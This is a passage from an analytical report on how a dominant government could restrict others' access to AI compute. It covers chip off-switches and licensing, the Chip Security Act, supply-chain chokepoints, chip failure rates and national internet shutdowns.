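A government could also set a legal limit on private clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans, and the agreement would preserve access to current AI. A Consolidator could use the same kind of limit to take that access away, but would have to set it much lower, because the compressed version of Kimi K3 described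 earlier needs only eight H200s. H200s do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s but have more memory, so eight of them would count as eight H100-equivalents, half the proposed limit.

### Hardware in other countries

Borders are the main obstacle to seizing the world's chips. About 10% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in China, including chips China makes itself, and about 18% is outside both China and the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Some of these are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, and the US government could order the owners to cut those companies off. The rest are in China. One million H100-equivalents there could run about 30,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once.

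The Consolidator could bargain for these chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by threatening sanctions. That is plausible for smaller countries. But their plan depends on China agreeing to join, and China would have little reason to give up its chips to an American government trying to make its dominance permanent. They acknowledge that even the agreement they propose, which has a much more benign aim, creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk".

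Sabotage is less risky than open attack because the attacker can deny it. The closest precedent is probably Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the damaged machines and went on enriching uranium. A data centre's owner could likewise replace damaged equipment if new chips were available, and would guard the site better afterwards.

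A military attack could destroy a large data centre, since it is a fixed building at a known address. The other side could no longer use it, but the Consolidator wouldn't gain any chips. Attacking a nuclear-armed state would also risk a catastrophic war. Even a limited exchange of strikes on data centres would be bad for the United States, because it has most of the world's AI compute and nearly all of the largest sites. China's sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. After the first strike, any government with chips left would have a strong reason to move them into small, hidden sites.

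Countries without nuclear weapons would find it harder to refuse. Malaysia has the world's fifth-largest AI data centre by power, DayOne's 473-megawatt site in Johor Bahru, and would probably close it to avoid a trade embargo or an air strike. But the government could secretly keep a few thousand chips in a military building. A state can hide chips much better than a company can, because it controls the electricity and customs records that inspectors would want to check, and it can imprison anyone who talks to them.

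## Switching chips off from a distance

Hiding a chip would not help its owner if the chip needed regular permission from the Consolidator to work. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or its firmware that reports on, limits or stops the chip's use. Most of these mechanisms can't switch a chip off, though politicians and journalists often call them all kill switches.

| Mechanism | What exists | What is only a design | What a Consolidator would gain |
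|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Software that some data centres run on newer Nvidia chips | Chips that stop if they can't prove where they are | A rough map of the chips |
| Usage reporting | Monitoring software that owners run for themselves | Tamper-proof reports on what a chip has computed | A list of who runs large jobs |
| Limits on linking chips | Slower connections, fixed at the factory | Caps on cluster size that an authority can change later | Rivals with small machines who can't build large ones |
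| Off-switches | None known in AI chips on sale | Chips that stop without a current licence | The power to stop chips it can't find or reach |

### What chips can already report

The usual way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its reply with its own secret key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the delay may come from the network rather than the distance.

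Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius has about twice the area of Greater London. This is accurate enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building it is in or who is using it.

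Nvidia has offered customers a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, since 2025. It uses communication delays and data that the servers report, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results to show US export-control auditors which chips they have and where. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use the tool. It gave no start date, and it has not explained what will happen to companies that decline.

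Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. Even if each had the computing power of four H100s, they would make up only about 1% of the world's AI compute. Voltgrid News also reports that the signed replies work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, two of Nvidia's newest chip generations. Other companies may track their own chips privately. Alphabet reportedly does so across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

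A Consolidator would gain little from location reports on a cloud company's chips, because the company's address is already in Nvidia's sales records. The reports would be more useful for noticing that chips had moved. If a thousand chips stopped reporting, or began to report from another country, investigators would at least know whom to question.

The Consolidator could use usage reports to identify which owners matter most. The reports would distinguish a university that runs a large open model for thousands of people from one that uses its chips for weather forecasts. The owner's monitoring software can already show how busy the chips are, but the owner controls those records. Reports that the owner can't alter are still at the design stage.

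Crude limits on linking chips already exist. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia made the A800 for the Chinese market in 2022. It was a version of the A100 chip that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A stricter design would cap the number of chips that can work together, which would hurt training far more than inference. With a cap of eight, someone could still run Kimi K3 on eight H200s, but could not train its successor.

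### How a lapsing licence works

An off-switch could work by offline licensing, which means that the chip runs only while it holds an unexpired cryptographic permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, its allowance of permitted operations is zero, so it can't do useful work.
2. The chip generates a long random number, called a nonce.
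3. The owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of governments. The owner can use the internet or have someone carry a storage device.
4. If the authoriser agrees, it signs the nonce with its private key, a secret number that nobody else has. The signed nonce is the licence.
5. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key that the manufacturer built into its circuits. The public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one.
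6. A valid licence adds to the allowance, and each operation uses some of it up. At zero the chip stops, and the cycle starts again.

Each nonce is new, so a licence works only once. Prepaid electricity meters in South Africa work similarly. The customer buys a 20-digit code and types it in, the meter checks it without a network connection, and the power goes off when the credit runs out.

A stop command is much weaker than a licence that needs renewing, because it works only if it reaches the chip. An owner who expects a stop command can unplug the network cable and carry on indefinitely. Petrie points out that no "off" signal can reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. With a licence, an owner who cuts the connection also cuts off the next renewal. The Consolidator only has to stop signing renewals, which it can do without finding the chip, sending it anything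 or even knowing that its owner is hiding it.

However, chips that stop by default could stop by accident if a war or a cable failure separated owners from the authoriser, because the chips would stop working as their licences ran out. Petrie suggests making licences last for days and arranging emergency channels such as satellite links. If all the private keys were destroyed, the chips would never work again, so he wants encrypted backups of the keys in several countries or regions.

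The length of the licence also determines how much time people have to respond to a cut-off. With daily licences, a Consolidator could shut down every rival data centre within about a day. With three-month licences, owners who had just renewed would have most of that period to bargain, retaliate or look for other chips.

### Embedded off-switches and flexHEG

Petrie's design puts thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data in one direction or another. An unauthorised user would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

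The blocks would need few extra transistors. Each needs fewer than 40,000, and an H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the chip's total. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so the design would still succeed if somebody unlocked a handful. A Consolidator worried about rival governments would probably accept that standard.

This proposal is for upcoming generations of chips. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware off-switch that would use the security hardware chips already have. He considers this the fastest way to deploy an off-switch, but concedes that it could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack because it may depend on a single component.

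*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. A flexHEG device is a sealed enclosure that contains an AI chip and a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also be set to destroy the chip.

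The guarantee processor can prove claims about the chip's work without revealing the details. For example, a government could show a rival that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without disclosing the actual amount. The processor can also enforce rules, such as requiring a licence for any computation above a certain size. Whoever has authority over the device, from its owner to a group of states, can change these rules by updating the firmware. The device might need an update every three months or so, and would block the chip if none arrived.

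Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible. They think the main components could be ready in the coming years, because companies want to protect their models and the United States wants to enforce its export controls. But they say several technical problems remain unsolved, and early versions may have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. Another limitation they list is that the system could govern only the frontier of AI, so someone could still run Qwen3.8 27B on a gaming card without permission.

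### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop advanced American chips from reaching China illegally. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) that August would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

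*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main parts of the bill's March text. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify.

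The bill would require chipmakers to make smuggling detectable, which they could do with chips that nobody can switch off. It would cover only techniques feasible on the day it becomes law, which would rule out an embedded off-switch that no manufacturer has built. The requirement would apply only to chips abroad, so it would give an American Consolidator no new power over the 72% of AI compute located in the United States, though the Consolidator could reach most of those chips through their owners anyway.

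The Senate version could go further. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, it would require location verification within 180 days and give the Commerce Department a year to study other mechanisms, including tamper prevention and workload verification (checking what a chip is being used for). If the department found them appropriate, it could require them within another two years. That could put tamper-resistant usage reporting into exported chips by the end of 2029.

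It is still unclear whether any of this will become law. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that Senate leaders would include the Act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment in an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so attaching a measure to it is a good way to get that measure enacted. But on November 18 Rehman wrote that negotiators were still working on the text and expected to release it in December.

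### Nvidia's position and China's suspicion

Nvidia opposed such measures for much of this period. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected "tracking and positioning" features in the H20, a chip Washington had just allowed it to sell in China. Nvidia replied that its products contained no kill switches, backdoors or spyware, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. It also urged American politicians to drop proposals for hardware tracking or disabling features, calling them a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

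The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also makes the security argument, warning in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that mandatory location features could make American chips less secure. This objection is much stronger against off-switches, because a flaw in one could let an intruder shut down a hospital's computers, while a flaw in a location check might reveal where a chip is.

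The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In private, Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) retells his account. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

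Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, but he has also designed chips himself, and Nvidia's announcement later in November makes his account more believable. A company that requires some customers to verify their chips' locations can hardly claim that verification is infeasible. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

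None of this is support for an off-switch, though Foster wants one. According to Reuters, he originally planned to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with the licence checked before the chip could connect.

China's suspicion limits how many chips an American off-switch could disable. If the Chinese government expects the US to disable its chips, it has a strong reason to buy Chinese ones instead, even if they are slower. Chinese manufacturers could build in off-switches too, but the Chinese government would presumably control them. An American Consolidator would then have to defeat or win over that government before it could switch off China's data centres, and by then it might no longer need to switch them off.

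### Chips people already own

The main weakness of all these designs is that they have to be in the chip before the customer gets it. Nobody can add Petrie's security blocks to an H100 already in a server, because the blocks are part of the chip's circuits. Somebody could perhaps put a sealed enclosure around an existing chip, but that would mean visiting every server, with the owner's cooperation or by force, and a Consolidator that could do this could take the chips instead.

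Firmware is easier to change. Nvidia could write an update that added a licence check to chips with suitable security hardware, and a government could order it to. But the chips' owners would have to install it. Large cloud companies might do so under orders, but a Consolidator can already control those companies. An owner who distrusted the update would keep the old firmware, and the chip would go on working.

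How much this matters depends on whether the Consolidator cares about its rivals' share of the world's compute or about the amount they have. Suppose every new chip had an off-switch and the world's compute continued to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. Even if no old chips failed, they would make up only 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

Compute without a switch would stay at about 40 million H100-equivalents over those three years, enough to run more than a million copies of Kimi K3 on the 32-chip arrangement that Hyperstack used. Off-switches in new chips could therefore take away everyone else's leverage fairly quickly, but they could not deny people the use of AI until the old chips wore out.

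Delay makes the Consolidator's problem worse. If the first chips with off-switches arrived three years from now and growth continued at the same rate, the stock of chips without them would by then be about 15 times as large as it is today.

A Consolidator that already controlled chip production would have little need for switches in new chips, since it could refuse to sell those chips to its rivals. Switches would be most useful in chips that people had bought before anyone was dominant. At that stage, manufacturers would have to persuade customers to accept the switches, or governments would have to agree on them for some other purpose.

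### Who would hold the keys

That other purpose would probably be safety. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to help rival states verify that neither is building dangerous AI, and they count threats to the balance of power among the problems it could solve. One objection is that a Consolidator would inherit the system. States might install off-switches in every large data centre to enforce a treaty, and twenty years later one government could use them to disable everybody else's chips. FlexHEG's flexibility makes this worse, because whoever controls the updates can replace the rules the states originally agreed.

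The standard reply is to split the authority. A chip could require signatures from several independent parties, so that no government could use the system alone. Petrie recommends this mainly to protect against key theft, because a thief with one party's key could not issue licences.

But a Consolidator that wants to shut off its rivals doesn't need to issue licences. It needs to prevent them. If there are n parties and a licence requires k signatures, the Consolidator can block a licence by controlling n − k + 1 of them. With five parties:

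| Signatures needed for a licence | Parties needed to license a chip alone | Parties needed to shut one off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

With n parties, the number of signatures needed to license chips and the number of refusals needed to shut them off always add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes licences harder to get also makes chips easier to shut off. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous training runs would tend to require many signatures, perhaps all of them, and any one party could then stop every chip in the system. Requiring only one or two signatures would protect access much better, but it would also let a reckless government approve almost anything, alone or with one ally.

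A veto is less dangerous if everyone has one. If the Consolidator refused to license its rivals' chips, they could refuse to license its own, and all of them would lose their data centres. This would be a powerful deterrent as long as the Consolidator's chips depended on the same signatures. A government with a large stock of older chips, or a secret factory making chips without switches, could veto everyone else while losing little itself.

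The key holders also have to be independent in practice. Five American companies would be a poor choice, since one government can give orders to all of them. Five governments would be better, but a Consolidator is by definition much stronger than the rest and might need to coerce only two or three. Split authority would do most to stop a slow takeover before any country was strong enough to threaten the others, and much less after that.

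Designers could reduce the danger more reliably by limiting what the switch can stop. Petrie and colleagues mention "irrevocably allowed workloads" as one kind of basic rule and, for small-scale users, a cap on cluster size as another. If a manufacturer fixed such rules in the circuits, a later Consolidator could not use the switch to stop a university from running an open model on eight chips, but could still stop it from training a large one. Rules in firmware would offer much less protection because the next update could remove them.

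FlexHEG could also make some access harder to take back. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could place its model on another state's devices, giving that state "irrevocable private black box access". The state could use the model but not copy or alter it. For a Consolidator to be unable to revoke this access, the devices would have to keep working without the Consolidator's updates, so the rule that blocks a chip after three months could not apply to them.

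## Chip factories and the wearing out of existing chips

A Consolidator that controlled chip production could keep all the new chips for itself and wait, without having to find the chips other people already had. Over the years, those chips would fail, and the ones that still worked would make up a shrinking share of the world's compute.

### The supply chain

A designer such as Nvidia draws up a chip's circuits. TSMC prints them onto silicon discs called wafers in its fabs (chip factories). It prints the finest details with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which make features smaller than a virus. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. TSMC then joins the processor and the HBM on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

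| Step | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon (US), Huawei (China) | Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% of compute shipped in late 2025 |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker |
| Fabs | TSMC (mostly in Taiwan) | Nearly all leading AI chips |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Most of the supply |
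| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly all for leading AI chips |

The design shares follow from the shipments listed in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and most of the rest comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

A leading AI chip needs every one of these steps, so a Consolidator could stop production for others by fully controlling any one of them. HBM and packaging would be the most precise targets. Epoch AI found that the four big American designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers go into products like phones and PCs, so cutting a country off from advanced wafers would also cut its supply of phones. An HBM embargo would affect little besides AI, though it would miss gaming cards and MacBooks, which use other kinds of memory.

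The Consolidator might not need an embargo at first, because a sufficiently rich buyer could keep HBM from other buyers by outbidding them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027.

No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. An American Consolidator could give orders to Nvidia, but it would need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate or give in. Allies have refused before. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (early 2025) reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted spare parts and upgrades for advanced Chinese fabs but let their companies keep servicing the machines already installed. The companies argued that if they left, trained Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work.

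### China's own production

China is the main gap in control over the supply of AI chips. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it makes Huawei's AI chips with older equipment that must expose some layers several times. The extra steps ruin more chips, but Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that the share of usable chips rose from 20% to 40% within about a year.

Huawei's 910C chip has nearly as much computing power as Nvidia's H100 but less memory bandwidth, according to a bank study cited by Tom's Hardware. A second Tom's Hardware article reports that Chinese companies have delivered 1.65 million AI chips, that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has dropped below 60%, and that China is five to ten years behind in data-centre chips. That gap is hard to reconcile with the 910C nearly matching the H100, which dates from 2022.

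Huawei's output is small by world standards, but it could replace all the chips that fail in China unless more than about 19% failed each year. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate it would ship 528,000 a year, about 19% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China can use.

However, some of that output may have depended on foreign parts that Huawei couldn't get again. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Its AI chips also relied on Korean HBM, which the United States barred China from buying in December 2024. The press had reported the planned ban six months earlier, and Huawei stockpiled HBM. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month alone. Once the stockpile is gone, China's ability to replace its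 chips will depend on how much HBM it can make itself.

### Obsolescence is not failure

A chip fails when it stops working. It becomes obsolete when its owner would do better to buy a newer one, even if the old one still works. In public arguments about how long AI chips last, people often confuse failure with obsolescence.

Epoch AI measured obsolescence by counting the years from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it, and found a median of 3.9 years. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, the financial analyst Gil Luria says chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value in three to four years, and the investor Michael Burry puts their realistic lifespan at two or three years.

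All of this assumes the owner can buy a better chip. Under an embargo, owners outside the Consolidator's circle could not, so they would keep their old chips running, and second-hand prices would probably rise. Even without an embargo, old chips remain useful for a long time. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts more research papers mentioning Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, than its successors the H100 and H200 combined.

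The claim that chips physically last "three years at most" has a weak source. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to a social-media post quoting an anonymous Google engineer, apparently from a paid interview. As counterevidence, it cites the Amazon cloud chief's statement in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, and Google's claim to have eight-year-old chips running at full use. Executives have reasons to make their hardware sound durable, but they are named sources talking about their own machines.

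### How often chips fail

Another popular figure, that 9% of AI chips fail each year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training on about 16,000 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and that Meta confirmed or suspected hardware trouble in about 78% of cases. A report described by TrendForce took the 220 stops due to graphics processors (GPUs) or their memory and scaled them to a full year, which comes to 9% of the chips.

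This treats every interruption as a dead chip. In a large training run, one fault can stop thousands of healthy chips, and the faulty one may work again after a restart. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies of such failures. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of the failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and could fix 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The rest needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, so not all of those were permanent losses either.

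Interruption counts can be a badly misleading measure of how fast chips wear out. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a newer Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, or 0.84 per server per year. If each interruption had destroyed a server, Meta would have lost most of its cluster within a year.

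Older supercomputers provide better evidence because their operators followed individual chips for years. Titan, an American machine that ran from 2012 to 2019, had 18,688 GPUs. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 GPUs from Titan's older batch, including replacements, of which 4,220 (22%) had a serious failure. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov and colleagues, 2020) puts the combined running time of Titan's GPUs at over 100,000 years, so the yearly rate of serious failures was roughly 4%.

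Titan's failures clustered around three and a half years, and many came from faulty resistors on the circuit boards. A newer batch had very few failures, although it had been running for less time. The 4% therefore partly reflects one manufacturing defect. But today's chips use far more power, and Luria says some run so hot they burn out.

Newer chips can also cope with some faults. The A40 and A100, for example, carry spare rows of memory and can swap one in when a row goes bad. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) recorded 63,253 GPU errors over 855 days on the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, but only six of the 848 A40 and A100 chips had a memory error too serious for automatic correction. The paper doesn't report how many chips Delta lost for other reasons, so this is not a total failure rate.

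### Repair, spare parts and gentler use

The highest failure rates are for hardware as a whole. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that 2% to 5% of its AI hardware failed each month, and that much of the failed hardware needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, 22% to 46% would be out of action after a year. A Consolidator could push its rivals toward such losses by withholding repairs and spare parts as well as new chips.

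Owners could repair many broken machines without new AI chips, because many faults lie in drives, cables or software. They could also take parts from other broken machines. Suppose a university system has 1,000 servers with eight chips each and loses 10% of the chips in a year. If nobody moves any chips, only about 430 servers will still have all eight. If technicians move working chips between servers, they can fill 900. Repaired machines may be less dependable, though. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines with earlier faults were more likely to fail again.

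Cooling also helps chips last longer. Titan's fans blew cold air upwards through each cabinet, and *SSH-Net* (2026) shows that the GPUs in the top cage failed sooner than those at the bottom. Goedecke reads the original study's chart as showing that over 90% of the best-placed GPUs in the bottom cage were still working after six years, a loss of less than 2% a year. Just over 60% of the worst-placed ones in the same cage were still working, a loss of about 8% a year. An owner who expects no replacements could therefore run chips cooler and more slowly, so that each does less work but lasts longer.

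A yearly loss of 5% to 10% seems a reasonable guess for owners who can do their own repairs. A loss of 25% is possible if they can't, or if recent chips turn out to be much less durable than Titan's.

### How long the chips would last

If a share d of the chips fails permanently each year, the stock after t years is:

surviving stock = starting stock × (1 − d)^t

| Yearly loss | Half gone after | Left after 10 years | Only 1% left after |
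|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60% | 90 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 35% | 44 years |
| 25% | 2.4 years | 6% | 16 years |

The last column is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. Solder and fans deteriorate with age, and eventually the right replacement parts become unavailable.

Even so, the existing chips would take a very long time to run out. If the world has about 40 million H100-equivalents and 28% of them are outside the United States, an American Consolidator would face about 11 million. If 10% of those were lost each year, nearly 4 million would remain after ten years. With Hyperstack's arrangement of 32 chips per copy, they could run about 120,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once.

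### How quickly the others would fall behind

The others' position looks much worse relative to a leader that keeps building. If the leader's stock grows 2.5-fold a year while everyone else's shrinks by 10%, the ratio of the leader's stock to theirs grows about 2.8-fold (2.5 ÷ 0.9) each year. The table starts with the leader holding 72% of the world's compute.

| Years after the cut-off | Others' chips still working | Others' share of world compute |
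|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 28% |
| 1 | 90% | 12% |
| 2 | 81% | 5% |
| 3 | 73% | 2% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

The leader's advantage doubles about every eight months, while the others take 6.6 years to lose half their chips. After three years, the others could still do nearly three-quarters of what they could do at the start, but the leader would have more than 50 times as much compute. How much power the others would have left depends on what they need the chips for.

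The failure rate hardly affects how fast the leader pulls ahead. With a yearly loss of 5%, the ratio grows 2.6-fold a year, and with 25%, it grows 3.3-fold. About nine-tenths of the change in the main example comes from the leader's growth, so better cooling and repairs would do little to stop the others from falling behind.

The growth rate is therefore the assumption to check. Epoch AI's 2.5-fold figure is for quarterly sales. The total stock of chips in use has grown slightly faster: Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 put its growth at 2.6-fold a year. So 2.5 is a fair figure for recent years, and perhaps a little low for a leader that also takes the chips other buyers would have had. Growth may slow, because Epoch AI sees some signs of slowing, though they are not statistically significant, and a Consolidator that turned away foreign customers would lose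 the money they now contribute to new factories. If the leader's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, its advantage would double every 16 months, which is still much faster than the others' chips would fail.

### What would change the result

Independent fabs would make the biggest difference. A country that makes enough chips to replace its losses won't run out, and China may already be able to do this if it solves its HBM problem. To avoid falling behind, China would have to expand its stock of chips as fast as the leader, about 2.5-fold a year. That is far harder with one supplier of older lithography machines than with the whole world's industry. TSMC is also building fabs in Japan and Germany. Either government could take over the buildings, but it would still need HBM, packaging and someone to maintain the machines.

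A war over Taiwan that destroyed TSMC's main fabs would also cut off most of the Consolidator's supply of new chips. If its existing chips then failed at the same rate as everyone else's, the ratio of its chips to theirs would stop changing. The slow route works only while the factories keep running, so the Consolidator would have to gain control of them without a fight that wrecks them.

Smuggling could postpone shortages. Another 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would replace more than two years of Chinese losses, if China loses 10% of its chips a year. But they would barely reduce the lead of a Consolidator that adds tens of millions a year.

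More efficient models would let people do more with the chips they have. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from better chips, which an embargo would withhold. But if better models and software alone halved the computation needed for each task every year, a stock of chips shrinking by 10% a year could do 1.8 times as much work after one year. People's practical access to AI would then improve even as their hardware wore out. The leader could use the same methods on its much larger stock, and would probably have other methods that it didn't publish.

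## Internet shutdowns and national firewalls

A government can cut network connections within hours, whereas existing chips take years to wear out. Controlling the network also lets it block access to models hosted in other countries, which it can't do by giving orders to its own AI companies.

States have two main tools for restricting internet access. A shutdown cuts most traffic for everyone in a country or region, usually for a limited time. A firewall runs continuously and blocks only selected traffic.

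### What each tool requires

A country's internet traffic reaches the outside world through gateways, where its networks connect to foreign ones. Iran's government controls the gateways and the operators that run them, so it can shut down the internet by giving an order to a few companies (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). This takes little special equipment, but it works only if the state has kept the gateways few and the operators obedient. The United States has thousands of independent networks and many cables to other countries, so its government would need far more companies to comply.

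A national firewall takes much longer to build than an internet shutdown takes to impose. It requires filtering equipment on operators' networks that compares each connection with a list of banned sites and services, and blocks or slows the ones that match. Somebody has to keep the list up to date. China began building its system in the late 1990s. Russia passed a law in 2019 that made operators install filtering equipment under the state's control.

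Most firewalls use a blocklist, which lets everything through unless the state has banned it. A white list, which blocks everything the state hasn't approved, is much harder to get around, but the country needs its own banks, shops, maps and messaging services for people to use while the rest of the internet is unavailable.

### Shutdowns in 2025 and 2026

The digital rights group Access Now and its partners documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (Rosson and Anthonio, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, 2026). Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together about half the total. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases. Seventy-five shutdowns continued into 2026.

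The number of shutdowns depends heavily on the definition. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists only 96 since January 2025, in 14 countries. Access Now's total is higher, probably in part because it includes bans on particular platforms, such as Nepal's four-day ban on 26 social media services. The cause of an outage also isn't always clear. When people in Moscow and St. Petersburg lost mobile and home connections on the morning of November 23, 2026, nobody knew why, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026).

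Iran has gone furthest in cutting off a large population. Access Now counted 11 shutdowns there in 2025, including one that cut nearly all international traffic for several days during the June war with Israel. On January 8, 2026, the government responded to mass protests with another near-total cut. It had lasted more than 90 hours when TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026) appeared, and it continued afterward.

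The longest shutdown began on February 28, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, and lasted 88 days. Traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level until the government began to restore access, and on May 26 it reached 40% of its high for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). Amjadi (2026), in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, describes the restoration as gradual. The government then returned to a firewall, which was stricter than before. In *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, Habibinia (2026) reports that a month later, users said connections were slower than before and Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN.

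Estimates of the cost are poor. MTV Lebanon reported that Iran's communications minister admitted the wartime restrictions had caused direct losses in the technology sector and the digital economy, but the report's headline gives no figure. The Internet Society put the GDP lost to shutdowns worldwide at about $83 million over 12 months, but that was before the 88-day cut. Iran's economy produces very roughly $1 billion a day. If the shutdown reduced that by 3%, it cost about $2.6 billion, some thirty times the Internet Society's worldwide figure.

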